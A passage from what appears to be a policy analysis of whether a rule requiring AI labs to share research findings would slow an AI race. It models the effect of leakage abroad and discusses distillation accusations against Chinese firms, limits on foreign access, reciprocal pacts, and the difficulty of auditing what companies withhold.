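|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 4.4 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 3.5 | 9.3 | 7.0 | 11.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 9.6 | 4.8 | 12.0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 9.8 | 5.7 | 15.5 |

If domestic labs share all their findings and nothing leaks abroad, they do half as much research and still reach the same capability, since each gets everything the other finds. The country doesn't fall behind its foreign rivals, but the policy doesn't slow the development of the most advanced systems either.

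But if half of all domestic findings leak to the foreign lab, that lab ends up 7.2 units ahead, because it gets findings without having to produce them and the domestic labs have less reason to produce their own. For the same reasons, a country that started with a lead would see it shrink.

In the last row, half of all findings would leak even without a sharing rule, and the foreign lab would be 9.8 units ahead. Complete domestic sharing would reduce the gap to 7.2, because the domestic labs would learn from each other and produce less for the foreign lab to copy. Whether sharing harms the country's position, as the security objection holds, depends largely on how much additional leakage it causes.

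### Distillation as evidence of leakage

Some leakage already happens through the products companies sell, because a developer can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

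Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. In July talks with the United States, Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither account is independent evidence, because US officials have a reason to attribute Chinese progress to copying and people close to the Chinese companies have a reason to credit the companies' own research.

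The accusations suggest that λ is above zero even though American companies publish little about their methods, but they don't establish its value. A distilled model can reproduce some of what the original does without revealing how the original was built, and the copying can start only once the foreign company has access to the original. A rival that relies on distillation may therefore follow closely for years and still find it hard to overtake the leader.

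If the US official is right, foreign rivals already get much of the benefit of American research, and a domestic sharing rule might give them little more. But the rule would spread the methods themselves, which distillation mostly doesn't, so rivals could gain from both. If Chinese progress instead comes mainly from Chinese research, American restrictions would do less to slow it, and an American sharing rule would leave a capable foreign competitor with its full incentive to race.

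### Keeping shared findings at home

Sharing also raises security concerns beyond commercial competition, because a method for building a stronger model may have military uses or help attackers break into computer systems. Each company that receives the method gives foreign governments another place to steal it from. Someone who thinks a foreign lead would be more dangerous than a fast domestic race can reasonably oppose sharing, even if it would slow that race.

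One reply is to restrict who receives the findings. Gan points out that publication limited to domestic labs would also need a limit on foreign access. The search orders set similar limits. The American one excludes competitors that threaten national security and lets recipients use the data only for listed purposes. The European one excludes companies controlled by countries that pose serious cybersecurity or data-protection risks. Recipients there must keep the data in a separate environment, and an independent auditor checks them before they get access, again within six months of the start, and every year after that.

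These safeguards work better for data than for ideas. An auditor can check whether a company has copied a file of search queries to another system. It is much harder to check whether an engineer who has read about a training method later uses it in a job abroad. Once a recipient builds the method into a product, foreign customers may also learn from the product's answers.

Sharing only among the leading domestic labs would reduce the number of possible leaks and avoid helping new competitors enter the race. But it would lose many of the benefits of openness and concentrate knowledge in a few companies, which is the opposite of what the search orders are meant to do.

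A reciprocal agreement would instead include the foreign lab. In the three-lab example, suppose every lab shares half of its findings with both others. Each lab's research falls from 8.9 to 4.4 units, and none falls behind the others. But each also receives half of what its two rivals find, so its capability stays at 8.9. Such an agreement slows progress only if the labs share more than half of their findings. If they share three quarters, research falls to 2.2 units and capability to 5.6.

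If both countries shared, neither would be the only one giving something up. But a modest sharing agreement would save money without slowing either country, and a larger one would give each more reason to do research in secret. A pact in which the leader offers knowledge in return for the laggard's restraint, as in Stafford and Trager's model, slows at least one side directly.

### Checking what a company holds back

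Even within one country, officials would have to know whether a company was sharing everything the rule covered. Google's first European offer shows that a company can meet a deadline and still share little of use. Google had a legitimate privacy reason to remove queries, but outsiders couldn't easily tell how many it needed to remove. An AI developer could similarly cite security as its reason for withholding a method, and that reason would sometimes be valid.

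The search engine DuckDuckGo has raised a similar concern about the new European rules. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* that rivals receiving the data must pass external audits, but no external auditor checks the figures Google reports for its own costs and filters. If those figures are wrong, rivals could pay too much or receive too little data without knowing it.

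The American order gives enforcers more access. A committee of five technical experts can interview Google's staff, inspect its systems and study its source code, all at Google's expense. An AI sharing rule would probably need something similar, though the experts would have a harder task. Search data are recorded automatically, so an inspector can compare what a company collected with what it released. But a research finding may exist only in an engineer's notes, or in a decision not to repeat a failed experiment, until someone writes it up.

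Delay would be another way to avoid sharing. Google's European duty to share data took effect in March 2024, and rivals will wait until January 2027 for data under the corrected terms. In the United States, the government filed its case in October 2020 and was still arguing with Google about the details of sharing six years later. In Gan's baseline model, the takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, so a sharing rule that took as long to enforce as these did could take effect after the race had ended.
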